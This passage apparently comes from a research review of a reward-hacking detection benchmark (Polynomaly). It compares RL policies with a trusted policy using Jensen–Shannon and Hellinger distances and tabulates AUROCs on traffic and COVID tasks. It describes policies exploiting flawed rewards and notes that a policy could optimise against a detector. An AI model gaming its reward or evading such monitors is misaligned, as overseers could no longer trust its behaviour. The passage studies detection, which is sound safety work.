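The two distances are the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. If the trusted policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each and the unknown policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.10 and the Hellinger distance is about 0.11. Unlike KL divergence, both are the same in either direction and stay finite when one policy never takes an action that the other does. The detector summarises the distances over the whole run by their mean or by their range, the gap between the largest and the smallest.

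The table shows the resulting AUROCs, with the number of problematic policies in brackets.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
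| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

The AUROC values range from 0.452, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.889, and every detector falls below 0.6 on at least one task. The groups are also very small. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05.

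The COVID task shows why the choice of summary statistic matters. The problematic policies tightened restrictions before there were visible signs of infection, so they may have differed sharply from the trusted policy only briefly. If the distance is 0.8 on five days out of 200 and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.02 but the range is 0.8. Averaging over all prompts could similarly hide the problem in a chatbot that misbehaves on a few kinds of prompt.

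Language models could be compared in a similar way, using their next-token probabilities at each point in a response. The average over the policy's own responses would resemble the KL divergence that RLHF already tracks. The main advantage of Polynomaly's set-up is that people have checked the reference. Miao and colleagues' later outlier measure also describes a whole policy with one number, but it compares responses with those of an SFT model, and it doesn't require anyone to have approved that model.

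Pan and colleagues suggest that developers could add a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the policy would then optimise against the detector, which would have to be robust to that optimisation. Their benchmark doesn't test this robustness, because none of its policies were trained against the detectors.
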